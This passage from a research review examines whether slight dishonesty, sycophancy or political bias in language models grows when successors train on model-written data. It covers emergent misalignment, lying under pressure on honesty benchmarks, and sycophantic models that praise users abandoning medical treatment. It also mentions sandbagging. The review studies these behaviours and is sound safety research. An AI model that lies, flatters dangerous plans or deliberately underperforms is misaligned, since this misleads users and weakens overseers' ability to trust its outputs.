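The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes continued use of human data as the standard remedy, but researchers still disagree about how much is enough. According to *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026), small fixed shares of real data are not sufficient, although Shumailov and colleagues found only minor damage when 10% of the data was real. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. Seddik and colleagues show that even a modest amount of real data prevents total collapse to a single output, but their guarantee that later models stay close to the first requires far more real data than generated data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a finding that accumulating data can avoid collapse but still leave a model worse than one trained only on real data.

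The theory also covers the most realistic case least well. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other’s Outputs?*, argue that developers keep some old data, add new web text and train on a selection from both. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) notes that theorists have paid little attention to repeated training that adds new human and generated text together. In Vu, Reeves and Wenger's analysis, training on text from other companies' models can teach a model things its own data lacked, but also makes different models more alike.

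Total collapse seems unlikely for a large developer that keeps its archive of human text. Shumailov told Science News, in *Here’s why turning to AI to train future AIs may be a bad idea*, that ordinary users will probably not notice collapse because companies check their data for drift, but that people building smaller models are more exposed. The gradual loss of rare details is harder to rule out. Other kinds of drift, such as growing political bias, can also occur in a chain of models that has not collapsed.

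Real data also pull the rate of dishonesty towards the rate in the human writing they contain. Suppose 10% of each generation's training data are human reports, 5% of which overstate their results, and each model reproduces the rate of overstatement in its training data exactly. If the first model overstates results in 1% of its reports, the rate rises to about 3.6% after ten generations and approaches 5%.

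### Ten generations with and without a filter

In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) looked more closely at what disappears. They ran fresh-start chains of ten generations with two openly available models of about seven billion parameters, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. They ran each condition five times, with each model writing 50,000 passages to train the next. The figures below are for LLaMA-2, and Mistral gave similar results.

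They tracked 50 types of sentence construction. By the tenth generation, the rarest quarter had kept 32% of its original variety and the most common quarter 88%. The software that identified the constructions was less accurate on rare ones, but correcting for this would raise the 32% only to about 39%. Rhetorical questions were largely gone after the third generation, while simple sentences with a subject, verb and object lasted to the end. Regular verb forms also replaced irregular ones, such as "wringed" for "wrung".

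Chance cannot explain losses of this size. A construction found in one passage out of a thousand would appear about 50 times in each set, and Suresh and colleagues' formula gives it only about a 1 in 5,500 chance of disappearing within ten generations. Guo and colleagues attribute the losses to convergence on the models' prior. Their generation settings, top-p sampling at 95% and a temperature of 0.8, probably contributed too, since the losses were greater at a temperature of 0.5 and smaller at 1.0.

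One measure, compositional structure, rose before it fell. It tracks how closely similarities in sentences' form match similarities in their meaning. "Mary gave a book to John" and "The teacher gave a prize to the student" match well because they share a structure and express the same relations. The score rose from 0.41 in the original text to 0.47 in generation 3, then fell to 0.31 by generation 10, so an experiment that stopped after three generations would have found an improvement. When the starting text was artificial, with perfectly regular grammar, the score still rose slightly, from 0.52 to 0.54, before falling to 0.33, so the early rise was not just the removal of irregularities from the original text.

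The study then compared three ways of choosing the training passages: keeping all of them, keeping a random 70%, and keeping the 70% that a larger model graded highest. The larger model checked whether a reader could answer questions from the passage, whether its statements were consistent, and whether a summary preserved its content.

| Measure at generation 10 | No filter | Random 70% | Best 70% |
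|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional structure (0.41 at the start) | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Variety of constructions, in bits | 3.14 | 3.21 | 4.28 |
| Regularity of English verbs (0.62 at the start) | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.71 |

The random filter made almost no difference, so the quality filter helped because of what it selected, not because it reduced the amount of data. A grader from a different model family gave nearly the same result for compositional structure (0.47).

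But a quality filter won't necessarily protect honesty. None of the three checks gives a passage a higher score for admitting doubt, and a grader that scores confident writing higher would remove more of the passages that do. If it kept 50% of them and 70% of all passages in each generation, their share would fall from 1% to about 0.03% in ten generations.

### Which side of honesty is rare

Lies are rare in a slightly dishonest model's outputs, but so are admissions of error or ignorance, because most answers don't call for one. Suppose 300 of a model's 10,000 reports concern failed experiments, and the model admits the failure in 200 and hides it in 100. Admissions then make up 2% of all reports and misleading claims 1%.

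If successors continue to treat failed experiments as a separate situation, the two-to-one ratio of admitted to hidden failures matters most. Under pure copying, two thirds of chains end up always admitting failure. The other third never admit it, for an overall dishonesty rate of 3%. A temperature below 1 makes the more common response even more common. If a single word determines which response the model gives and the temperature is 0.8, models admit nearly every failure after ten generations. If the first model had hidden 200 failures and admitted 100, they would hide nearly every failure instead.

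If successors begin to lose that distinction, the outlook for honesty is worse. Admissions of failure depend on rare wording, whereas a report that hides a failure reads much like the 9,700 reports of successful experiments. The loss of rare text could then remove the admissions and leave the misleading reports, even though the admissions were originally twice as common.

This is an inference, since no published experiment appears to have counted admissions of error or ignorance along a chain of models. The results from Guo and colleagues give it some indirect support, because the first constructions to disappear were ones whose use depends on context, and the use of admissions also depends on context.

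More direct evidence comes from a single round of training. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) counted ten words that often signal doubt, such as "wait", "perhaps" and "maybe", in a model's reasoning on mathematics problems. The average was 182.5 per answer when the model worked alone and 8.8 when it had seen the solution. Answers written after seeing the solution were also much shorter, but even per thousand tokens (words or parts of words) the count fell by about two thirds. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers it had written after seeing the solution. Its score on AIME24, a competition test, fell from 55% to 20%, while training on 800 correct answers it had written alone lowered the score only to 51%.

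Those 800 answers could all have been honest. They sounded sure because the model that wrote them had seen the solution. A successor that copies their tone has not seen it, so confidence that was justified in one model can become misleading in the next. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) reports a related effect, in which models fine-tuned on their own correct reasoning with expressions of doubt suppressed became less likely to correct themselves.

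The closest experiment over several generations is in *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026). A small model answered 3,000 questions and trained on its own answers, and repeated this five times, keeping its weights from one round to the next. Its accuracy on a separate multiple-choice test barely changed, from 57.3% to 56.7%, but its confidence rose. Among the fifth of its answers that it was most confident about, the share that were correct fell from 87% to 80%. Confidence here was calculated from the probabilities the model gave to each option, so the result does not show whether the model would also have stopped writing "I'm not sure".

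The increase was not inevitable. In theory, a model trained on random samples of its own output should not change on average, as the Bayesian account predicts for continued-weights chains. Sumit and colleagues traced most of the narrowing in the model's answers to training on each answer twice, and the rest to top-p sampling. In a single run without either, the variety of answers stayed level. When half of the model's answers were replaced with the correct ones from the question sets, the model was less confident after five rounds than its accuracy justified.

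## One-generation experiments: how much dishonesty a small amount of bad data produces

In the Bayesian models of repeated learning, a successor ends up between its original behaviour and the behaviour in its training data. But in fine-tuning, a few bad examples can make a model misbehave at a higher rate than its training data does, and in situations the examples didn't cover. If slight dishonesty spreads like this, the gain in a single generation could be well above 1.

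### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces many other kinds. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws and gave no warning of them. The resulting model praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about factual questions (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026).

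Models trained on secure code did not change in this way. Models trained on the same flawed code also showed no such change on the standard test questions when the users in the training data had asked for the code for teaching purposes. Betley and colleagues suggested that such a request can explain the flawed code without implying a malicious author.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect by training models on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. They think models learn to imitate many characters during pretraining, including malicious ones, and that training on bad advice strengthens the malicious characters because they are more likely to give it. The model would then behave like those characters in other ways too. As evidence, they found a pattern of internal activity linked to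 toxic characters. Strengthening the pattern made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

Some of the effect may come from fine-tuning on any unusual data. *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence in this field, describes a model that gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time after training on harmless but crude preferences. An earlier study found a rate of 4.0% after training on malicious code. A fair test therefore needs a comparison model trained on ordinary data.

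### Lying after training on wrong answers

Most of this research counts harmful answers, but Hu and colleagues studied lying. They fine-tuned three openly available models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B) on roughly 5,000 to 10,000 examples each from programming, mathematics and medicine. The examples for each subject came in three versions, one correct, one with subtle errors and one with severe errors.

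They measured honesty with three parts of MASK, the benchmark of lying under pressure, and with DeceptionBench, a set of 180 scenarios. In DeceptionBench, an answer counts as deceptive if it contradicts the belief and reasoning the model has just written down.

On MASK's "provided facts" section, Llama was honest in 57% of cases after training on correct mathematics and in 34% after training on wrong mathematics. For medicine, the figures were 55% and 38%. The difference was larger for financial advice, with 49% honest answers after training on correct advice and 15% after training on severely wrong advice. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training on risky financial advice cut the MASK honesty of the larger Llama-3.3-70B from 56% to 46%.

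The pattern has exceptions. Qwen2.5-7B was honest in 44% of the "disinformation" cases before any fine-tuning, 86% after training on correct medical advice, and 98% after training on severely wrong advice. Training on correct code cut its honesty about statistics from 50% to 12.5%. Fine-tuning on correct data can evidently raise or lower these scores a lot.

### Diluting the bad data

A slightly dishonest model writes mostly honest text, so the most relevant experiment is the one in which Hu and colleagues added wrong medical advice, in varying proportions, to 10,000 ordinary instruction-following examples. At 1%, that is about 100 bad examples.

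Their best-known result is that 1% of bad data cut honesty by more than 20% relative to the model's score before fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-7B's score on "provided facts" fell by a quarter, or about 15 percentage points, from 58.8% to about 44%. If every other answer counts as dishonest, its dishonesty rate rose from 41% to 56%, a factor of about 1.4.

For Llama, the paper contradicts itself. The text gives an 8% fall at 1% bad data, while the detailed results show a small rise, from 47.8% before fine-tuning to 50.4%. But the untuned model is a poor comparison here, because the ordinary examples alone had raised honesty to 62.8%. Against that figure, the detailed results show a clear effect:

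| Bad data added | Honest answers, "provided facts" | Fall compared with ordinary data alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8% | – |
| 1% | 50.4% | 12 points |
| 2% | 43.1% | 20 points |
| 5% | 44.2% | 19 points |
| 10% | 39.4% | 23 points |
| 20% | 33.9% | 29 points |
| 30% | 35.8% | 27 points |

Making 1% of the training data bad lowers scores nearly half as much as making 30% of it bad. The scores are consistent with a test of 274 questions, on which two models could differ by about 8 points by chance. With 1% bad data, the scores of both Llama and Qwen fall by more than that.

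Other measures give weaker support. Llama's honesty about statistics was 29% with or without the 1% of bad data, since the ordinary examples had already lowered it from 71%. On DeceptionBench, Llama's deception rate did not clearly rise until 30% of the data was bad, and the rise had mostly disappeared at 50%. Qwen's deception rate rose from 18.9% to 22.8% with 2% bad data, a difference of only about seven scenarios out of 180. When Hu and colleagues used a different set of ordinary examples, Qwen's rate did not rise noticeably at any proportion of bad data up to 50%.

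A follow-up in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) applied the method to four larger models, with 27 billion to 235 billion parameters. With 1% of bad medical data, dishonesty on "provided facts" was about 30 points higher than before fine-tuning in Qwen3-235B and about 24 points higher in Seed-OSS-36B. Reducing the bad data from 50% to 1% lowered dishonesty only modestly. The increases are again relative to the untuned models, so ordinary fine-tuning may explain part of them. Still, they make it less likely that only small models respond so strongly to a small amount of bad data.

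### When biased users choose the data

Hu and colleagues also simulated a developer that trains a chatbot on conversations its users liked. Llama-3.1-8B played a therapist, and other models played the clients. Biased clients wanted support for harmful ideas, such as starting to drink again after alcoholism. Each client rated the replies, and the researchers retrained Llama on the 10,000 best-rated conversations. This experiment is closer to a real generation than the others because the model was trained on its own replies.

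Deception rates on DeceptionBench rose with the share of biased users:

| Biased users | Deception rate after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | 27.9% |
| 10% | 30.5% |
| 20% | 28.8% |
| 50% | 33.5% |
| 100% | 36.5% |

The researchers concluded that 10% biased users were enough to increase deception. They compared the resulting deception rate of 30.5% with the untuned model's 26.9%, a gain of 1.13. But retraining with no biased users already gives a gain of 1.04, and the remaining difference is about five scenarios, well within chance. The overall trend is better evidence than the 10% result. Preference training on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations also raised deception, to 31.1% with 10% biased users and 32.2% when all users were biased.

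### Why the shape of the response matters

Whether a slight bias grows over a chain depends on how a model responds to small doses. Let d be the share of misleading examples in the training data, and f(d) the share of misleading answers from a model trained on them. If that model writes the next training set and misleads there equally often, then

d(t + 1) = f(d(t)),

and the gain is f(d)/d. Dishonesty grows wherever f(d) is larger than d.

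If the response is steep at low doses and then levels off, for example f(d) = 0.30 × d/(d + 0.05), training data that are 1% misleading produce a model that misleads 5% of the time. If small doses instead do very little, as in f(d) = 0.50 × d²/(d² + 0.04), the curve has a threshold at 10%, where training data that are 10% misleading produce a model that misleads exactly 10% of the time.

| Generation | Steep response, from 1% | Threshold, from 5% | Threshold, from 15% |
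|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 5.0% | 15.0% |
| 1 | 5.0% | 2.9% | 18.0% |
| 2 | 15.0% | 1.1% | 22.4% |
| 3 | 22.5% | 0.1% | 27.8% |
| 4 | 24.5% | under 0.01% | 32.9% |

With the steep response, dishonesty climbs towards 25% even from a tiny seed. With the threshold, it dies out within a few generations from a 5% seed but climbs towards 40% from a 15% seed. The curves are illustrations, not fitted to data. They also assume that clean data produce a completely honest model. This is far from true on MASK, so in practice f would describe the extra dishonesty that the bad data cause.

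Hu and colleagues' results on "provided facts" look like the steep curve, while studies of broader misbehaviour look more like the threshold. Wang and colleagues kept the training set at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. Misalignment appeared at 25% for subtly wrong health advice and at 75% for insecure code. The internal pattern linked to toxic characters had already strengthened at 5%, when the test questions still detected no misalignment. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, saw noticeable effects on GPT-4o's moral alignment only when more than 75% of the data was wrong, although they also warn, inconsistently, that 10% is enough to make a model less safe.

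Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary chat, and found that how often it gave misaligned answers depended on the format of the prompt. On standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. When the prompt asked for the answer in a code-like format, 22% were misaligned with 20% insecure code in the training data, and 25% with 90%. The ordinary chat had confined the bad behaviour to prompts that resembled the insecure code.

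A slight dishonest bias concentrated in one situation, such as reports on failed experiments, could behave the same way. The share of misleading data could be far above the threshold in that situation, even if it stays below the threshold in the dataset as a whole.

It is also unclear whether misalignment depends more on the share of bad examples or on their number. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on bad career advice with no good data mixed in. Training on 59 examples (1% of the set) had little effect, but 295 examples (5%) produced about as much misalignment as all 5,900. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), adding unrelated chat to bad advice weakened the misalignment only slightly. If the number matters more, a low percentage of bad data is less reassuring in a large training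 set, because 0.1% of a million examples is still a thousand.

### Whether these results imply a gain above 1

None of these experiments trained a second model on the first one's answers, so they give f(d) only for data that someone else wrote. Hu and colleagues' bad examples were deliberately wrong medical advice. A slightly dishonest model's worst outputs might be much milder and might not suggest a malicious author.

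Subtle errors in training data are not necessarily safer than obvious ones. Wang and colleagues found that subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, and in the follow-up on larger models, subtle errors often did as much damage as severe ones. The choice of examples also matters a great deal. In experiments by Paulo and colleagues, one selection of 5% of the bad advice led to misaligned answers about 60% of the time, while another selection of the same size did so only about 20% of the time.

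The larger difficulty is that the tests and the training data contain different kinds of prompts. With 1% of bad data, Llama told about 12 more lies per 100 questions that put it under pressure. Most prompts that developers use to generate training data don't apply pressure. If 2% of them did, the extra lies would make up only about 0.25% of the next training set. They would match the effect of the original 1% only if at least 8% of the prompts applied pressure, assuming that a lie under pressure does as much damage in training as a piece of wrong medical advice.

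The successor might also copy the bad advice directly, which would add to this. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* that misalignment spreads more readily to prompts with the same task, such as giving advice, than to prompts on the same topic. A model that learned to overstate medical summaries would therefore probably also overstate financial summaries, which are common in training data.

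A single generation of training can produce far more dishonesty than the share of bad examples suggests, but these experiments don't establish that the effect would sustain itself in later generations. There is some evidence that it wouldn't, since emergent misalignment has shrunk in experiments where models trained on their own answers.

### Undoing the damage with good data

Later training on good examples can reverse emergent misalignment quickly. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then on about 120 examples of secure code, and the rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%, although health is unrelated to insecure code. Askin and colleagues trained models with 7 billion to 14 billion parameters on good data from 12 combinations of topic and task, and most combinations reduced misalignment to nearly zero.

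The recovery isn't always so complete. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions, then on the correct answers to the same questions. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, using the worst of ten answers to each prompt. After the correction, the largest model's score fell from 0.80 to 0.18, but the average over all three sizes fell only from 0.71 to 0.43, compared with 0.07 before any fine-tuning. For the smallest model trained on insecure code, the correction did not help.

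Some of the fastest recoveries may also be misleading. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to reverse the misalignment, and a second round of risky advice had no effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again.

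A model can remain slightly misaligned even after further training on a large amount of good data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful and honest chat answers. Afterward, misalignment on the standard questions was close to zero, and the model's score on a test of truthfulness had recovered. On prompts with the code-like format, 0.41% of answers were still misaligned, about ten times the rate without that format. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

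These studies mostly counted harmful answers, so they don't show how well retraining removes lies that contradict a model's own beliefs. If some dishonesty similarly remains after retraining, later bad data could add to it in a continued-weights chain. In a fresh-start chain, it would disappear unless the developer happened to use the prompts that bring it out.

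## Experiments that plant a trait and follow it for many generations

A little bad data can make the next model more dishonest than the data itself, but only a longer chain can show whether the extra dishonesty lasts. Roe and colleagues gave models a conspicuous trait, had them write training data for a successor, and repeated this for up to 20 generations. In most chains the trait held steady or faded. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Amplification*, followed a political slant through ten generations of an older model, and there the slant grew. (These are not the researchers behind *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*.)

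### How the chains worked

Roe and colleagues planted seven traits, including sycophancy and misalignment. For sycophancy, the seed conversations showed an assistant praising whatever the user proposed, such as a plan to replace all their books with rocks. The researchers fine-tuned a model on a few of these conversations and then asked it for advice about work, health and personal dilemmas. Its answers became the training data for the next model. Unless stated otherwise, these were fresh-start chains, in which every new model started from the original weights.

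The experiments used Qwen3 and Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and three training methods. Two are forms of imitation: fine-tuning on chat answers, and training on free-form documents that stand in for model-written web pages. The third is direct preference optimization (DPO).

Models differ in how many examples they need to pick up a trait. For each model and trait, the researchers therefore searched for the smallest seed sets that pushed the trait score past 5%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and started chains from each set. They also varied how many examples each generation wrote for the next.

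A chain counts as amplifying if its average trait score is at least 15 points above the seeded model's in any generation from the fourth onwards. This is a lenient test for growth, because one high reading is enough. But a chain that starts above 85 cannot qualify, because the maximum score is 100.

### Imitation mostly kept or lost the trait

Traits neither grew nor faded much when there was plenty of data. When each generation wrote 250 or 1,000 chat answers, the mystical tone stayed at roughly the same level, and it lasted for 20 generations when there were enough seed examples. This fits the Bayesian account, in which larger training sets slow the return to the original model's behaviour.

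Results were erratic when there was little data. Superstitious optimism grew in a chain that began with 24 seed examples and passed on 30 or 40 answers per generation, but it fell almost to zero by the sixth generation in a chain that began with 26. If the seed's strength drove growth, the larger seed set should not have weakened the trait, so the particular examples, or chance, probably mattered more. Misalignment showed no sustained growth in the chat chains.

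The document chains covered three traits: the mystical tone, misalignment and pessimism about NVIDIA shares. Of 270 trials, 12 met the definition of growth, with five for the mystical tone, five for pessimism about NVIDIA and two for misalignment. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, misalignment grew when each generation wrote 30 documents but held steady or declined with 50. Some cases of growth were more robust than the chat results, since growth also appeared with several other batch sizes and learning rates.

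Growth that appears with 30 documents but disappears at 50 is unlikely to matter much in a training run that uses millions. But the experiments involved fine-tuning finished models on small sets, and Roe and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to pretraining.

### Repeating the runs that grew

The researchers then repeated some of the chat chains in which the trait had grown, ten times for each setting, with the same amounts of data but new random seeds. (A random seed is a number that sets the chance elements of a run, and is unrelated to the seed data.) In one version they kept the original seeded model and reran only the later generations, and in the other they retrained the seeded model too.

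| Trait | Grew again, same seeded model | Grew again, seeded model retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Mystical tone | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| NVIDIA pessimism | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Superstitious optimism | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Sycophancy | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Hopelessness | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Hopelessness, continued weights | 16 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| All | 43 of 170 | 1 of 170 |

Low figures are to be expected here, because the researchers picked settings in which a trait had already grown once, and some of that growth was surely luck. In one setting, superstitious optimism did not grow again in any of ten runs. Sycophancy grew again in five of ten runs in one setting and never in the other three. Hopelessness was the exception, growing again in more than half of the runs that kept the seeded model.

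The near-zero figure in the right-hand column mainly shows how hard it was to plant the trait twice with the same number of examples. For hopelessness, going from 14 seed examples to 16 moved the seeded model from the 5% level to the 40% level, and two more examples pushed it past 80%. Roe and colleagues explain that because the response was so steep, a retrained model often failed to pick up the trait at all, which left the chain with nothing to amplify.

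A response that steep resembles the threshold curve described earlier, where a trait dies out below a certain dose and grows above that dose. Such a curve would also explain why the hopelessness chains either shot up or collapsed, with little in between. If dishonesty behaved the same way, a slight bias would usually start below the threshold and die out. The comparison is loose, however, because the dose here was the number of seed examples, all of which showed the trait strongly, whereas a slightly dishonest model produces a few misleading answers among many honest ones.

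### The exception: preference training on continued weights

Traits grew much more reliably under repeated preference training. In each round, the preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model, and training continued from the latest model's weights. Roe and colleagues meant this to represent a developer who keeps updating a product for users who always prefer the newest version's answers.

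The researchers report results for four traits on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The mystical tone rose strongly, contempt for humanity rose moderately, and misalignment barely rose. Superstitious optimism rose in every run with at least 80 answer pairs per round. Sycophancy was not among the four, but they name it as a natural candidate for this kind of growth. They also mention sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on tests of its abilities, because training that rewards cautious answers could reinforce it.

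A simplified case shows why the starting weights matter so much. Suppose an answer either misleads or doesn't, with probability p of misleading, and let x be the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). The original model has log-odds x₀ and generation j has xⱼ. A model that fully minimises the DPO loss moves away from its starting weights by

(xⱼ₋₁ − x₀)/β,

where β sets the penalty for moving. Training that stops early covers only part of this distance. If c is the multiplier it actually achieves, then

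- with continued weights, xⱼ − x₀ = (1 + c)(xⱼ₋₁ − x₀);
- with restarts from the original model, xⱼ − x₀ = c(xⱼ₋₁ − x₀).

With continued weights, the distance from the original model grows for any positive c. The penalty doesn't stop this, because in each round it applies only to movement from the latest model, not to movement in earlier rounds. Suppose c is 0.3, the original model misleads 1% of the time, and the seeded model misleads 2% of the time. With continued weights, the rate reaches 12% after five rounds and 99% after ten. With restarts, it drops to 1.2% after one round and then continues toward 1%.

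These figures leave out chance, which would have a large effect when the bias is slight. In a set of 160 pairs with those starting rates, about three pairs would have a misleading answer only on the preferred side and one or two only on the rejected side, so a round could easily push the model in the opposite direction from the bias. Larger preference sets would make this less likely.

Restarting from the original model mostly removed the growth in the experiments, as the formula predicts when c is below 1. But this result depends on light training. The experiments used β between 0.025 and 0.4, so complete training would give a c between 2.5 and 40, and traits would then grow even with restarts. The standard runs made one pass over at most 160 pairs and evidently stopped far short of completion. The only configuration that showed growth despite restarts combined a constant learning rate with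 a much larger set of pairs in each round. Its score stopped rising after the second round, which the simplified formula does not explain.

Continuing the weights from one generation to the next was not enough to cause growth without the preference training. Roe and colleagues found no growth when they repeatedly trained a single model on its own documents. For hopelessness in chat, continuing the weights changed which seed sizes led to growth but not the overall pattern. This agrees with the Bayesian prediction for continued-weights chains.

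The rule that the newest answer always wins is also a strong assumption. A rater who checks an overstated report against the figures would often prefer the older, more accurate version, and the same procedure would then reduce the overstatement. A rater who likes good news would tend to increase it.

### What growth cost

Most models in which a trait grew also became worse at writing. By the last generation, the most superstitious chat model produced almost nothing but lucky emojis. Hopeless models repeated apologies or echoed the prompt. The misaligned documents stayed grammatical but turned into short, repetitive insults. Roe and colleagues describe this loss of coherence as a natural shield, since few developers would release such a model or want its text as training data.

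Preference training avoided part of this problem. Coherence scores mostly stayed high while the trait grew, apart from a few runs with a weak penalty and larger training sets, though sentences became much shorter. By one measure, the model was choosing among more plausible next words in the runs where optimism grew, so it had not simply settled on one stock reply. It was choosing among fewer in the runs where coherence broke down.

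Sycophancy is the most worrying of the imitation results because a fluent answer that flatters a dangerous plan is much easier to miss than a screen of four-leaf clovers. The amplified models relied on stock phrases of praise, but their text remained fluent. When users planned to stop their medication or replace surgery with essential oils, the models called this brave or inspiring and never advised against it.

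Loss of coherence seems to offer little protection against slight dishonesty. The models that lost coherence had reached extreme levels of a trait, and nothing in these experiments suggests that a model's writing would get worse if the share of its reports that were misleading rose from 1% to 5%.

### A political slant that grew in GPT-2

Wang and colleagues studied a bias that was already in the model. They used GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and 1,518 news articles divided equally among left-leaning, centre-leaning and right-leaning American outlets. They split each article into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model generate the next 64 tokens after each block. A separate classifier labelled the resulting articles as left, centre or right.

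Before any fine-tuning, the classifier labelled 46.8% of GPT-2's articles as right-leaning, 47.9% as centre and about 5% as left-leaning. After fine-tuning on the balanced human articles, the right-leaning share was about 54%. The researchers then trained the model on its own articles for ten more generations, and the share peaked at 67.6%. Each round further trained the existing model, a setup called a continued-weights chain.

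In one example of the shift, the original article was an NBC News piece about the electoral reasons behind Donald Trump's immigration policy. The version from generation 0, the model fine-tuned only on human articles, dropped the criticism and changed "undocumented" to "illegal" immigrants. By generation 4, the text called Trump "a man of action" and attributed one of his executive orders to Barack Obama. Much of the shift came from omission and emphasis, as it might in a slightly dishonest report.

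The text also degraded. By generation 10, much of the same article was the phrase "the president" repeated, and the classifier still gave it a 58% chance of being right-leaning. Labels mean little for text this repetitive, so the earlier generations are better evidence. Perplexity mostly improved during the decline because repetition is easy to predict, so a developer who tracked only perplexity could have missed the problem.

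The researchers tried three countermeasures:

- *Overfitting*: training for 25 passes over the data instead of five. This reduced the slant in early generations but not later ones, and it made the text worse.
- *Preservation*: keeping a random 10% of the human articles in every round.
- *Accumulation*: training each generation on all the earlier data as well as the new.

In the first preprint of *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) concluded that preservation and accumulation worked against both the slant and the collapse. Both methods did so in the balanced chain, ending with right-leaning shares of about 42% and 43%, below even the untrained model's. In the published version, Wang and colleagues instead conclude that the slant can keep growing even when the collapse has been dealt with.

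The revised study includes a second chain that began with centre-leaning articles. In that chain, preservation kept the text from collapsing, but the share of slanted articles rose from 72.9% to 88.2%. Both results make sense if preserved data move a model towards whatever those data contain, as in the earlier example of human reports. A balanced archive would then work against a slant, but a one-sided archive couldn't restore balance.

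### Whether slant and collapse have separate causes

The published study presents two further arguments that bias can grow without collapse. One is a simulation that avoids the random loss of rare data. In each round, the current model generates data and sets the weight of each data point. The estimates moved towards the initial bias and clustered more and more tightly around it. Without the weighting, they stayed where they were.

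The weighting more or less guarantees this outcome. If a model weights its own data by its own probabilities, it squares the odds in every round. A 60% preference rises to 69% after one round and 84% after two, while a 1% behaviour falls to 0.01% after one. So this mechanism strengthens what a model already does most of the time and removes what it does rarely. Slight dishonesty would usually fade, and would grow only where misleading answers were already in the majority.

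The other argument is about individual neurons, the small units that make up the network. Wang and colleagues compared 66 versions of GPT-2 and looked for neurons whose weights changed along with the slant or with text quality. The first preprint links 553 of the 9,216 neurons to the slant and only one to quality. When the comparison uses the neurons' activity instead of their weights, the counts are 3,062 and two.

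That difference is striking, but it is only weak evidence of separate causes, because two sets will hardly overlap when one has a single member. The test may have missed neurons involved in quality, since quality could decline through small changes spread across the whole network. The correlations also don't show that any of these neurons caused the slant.

### A direct comparison of the two kinds of chain

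In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) ran both kinds of chain on the same bias. They trained a small Qwen model on short biographies of people in 28 occupations, then for five rounds on biographies it had written itself. In the "opening lines" version, the model completed biographies from their first 30 human-written tokens, so about half of the text was still human. In the "examples" version, it wrote whole biographies after seeing three human-written ones.

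The main measure compares how often the model recognises the right occupation in men's and women's biographies. A higher score means a larger difference between the sexes. The last column gives the final score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. The model started at 42.1%, and guessing yields about 25%.

| Chain | Gap at start | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Final MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued weights, opening lines | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.9 | 19.4 | 32.1% |
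| Continued weights, examples | 13.2 | 16.4 | 15.6 | 13.5 | 24.6% |
| Fresh start, opening lines | 13.2 | 17.5 | 14.2 | 17.9 | 39.1% |
| Fresh start, examples | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 18.9 | 37.3% |

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that the bias grows in both kinds of chain, and more strongly with continued weights. The evidence for the first claim is better than for the second. All 20 later readings were above the starting value of 13.2, but the chains share that starting value, so an unusually low first reading would produce the same pattern. Of the two chains with continued weights, one ended with the largest gap and the other fell back almost to where it began. SoFA, a separate stereotype measure, doubled in the chain that ended with the largest gap and rose less in the other three.

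The fresh-start chains count against the idea of a shield, because a bias can evidently grow in a model that still works. In the version with examples, the gap rose from 13.2 to 18.9 while the model's accuracy at recognising occupations rose from 80% to 82% and its MMLU score fell by about five points. The paper also cites falling perplexity as a sign of health, but perplexity was measured on each round's own training data, and generated text is easier to predict.

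Much of the growth came in the first round. In the fresh-start chain with opening lines, the gap rose from 13.2 to 17.5 in that round and was only 17.9 four rounds later. If it had grown by the same proportion in all five rounds, it would have reached more than 50.

### Why the studies disagree

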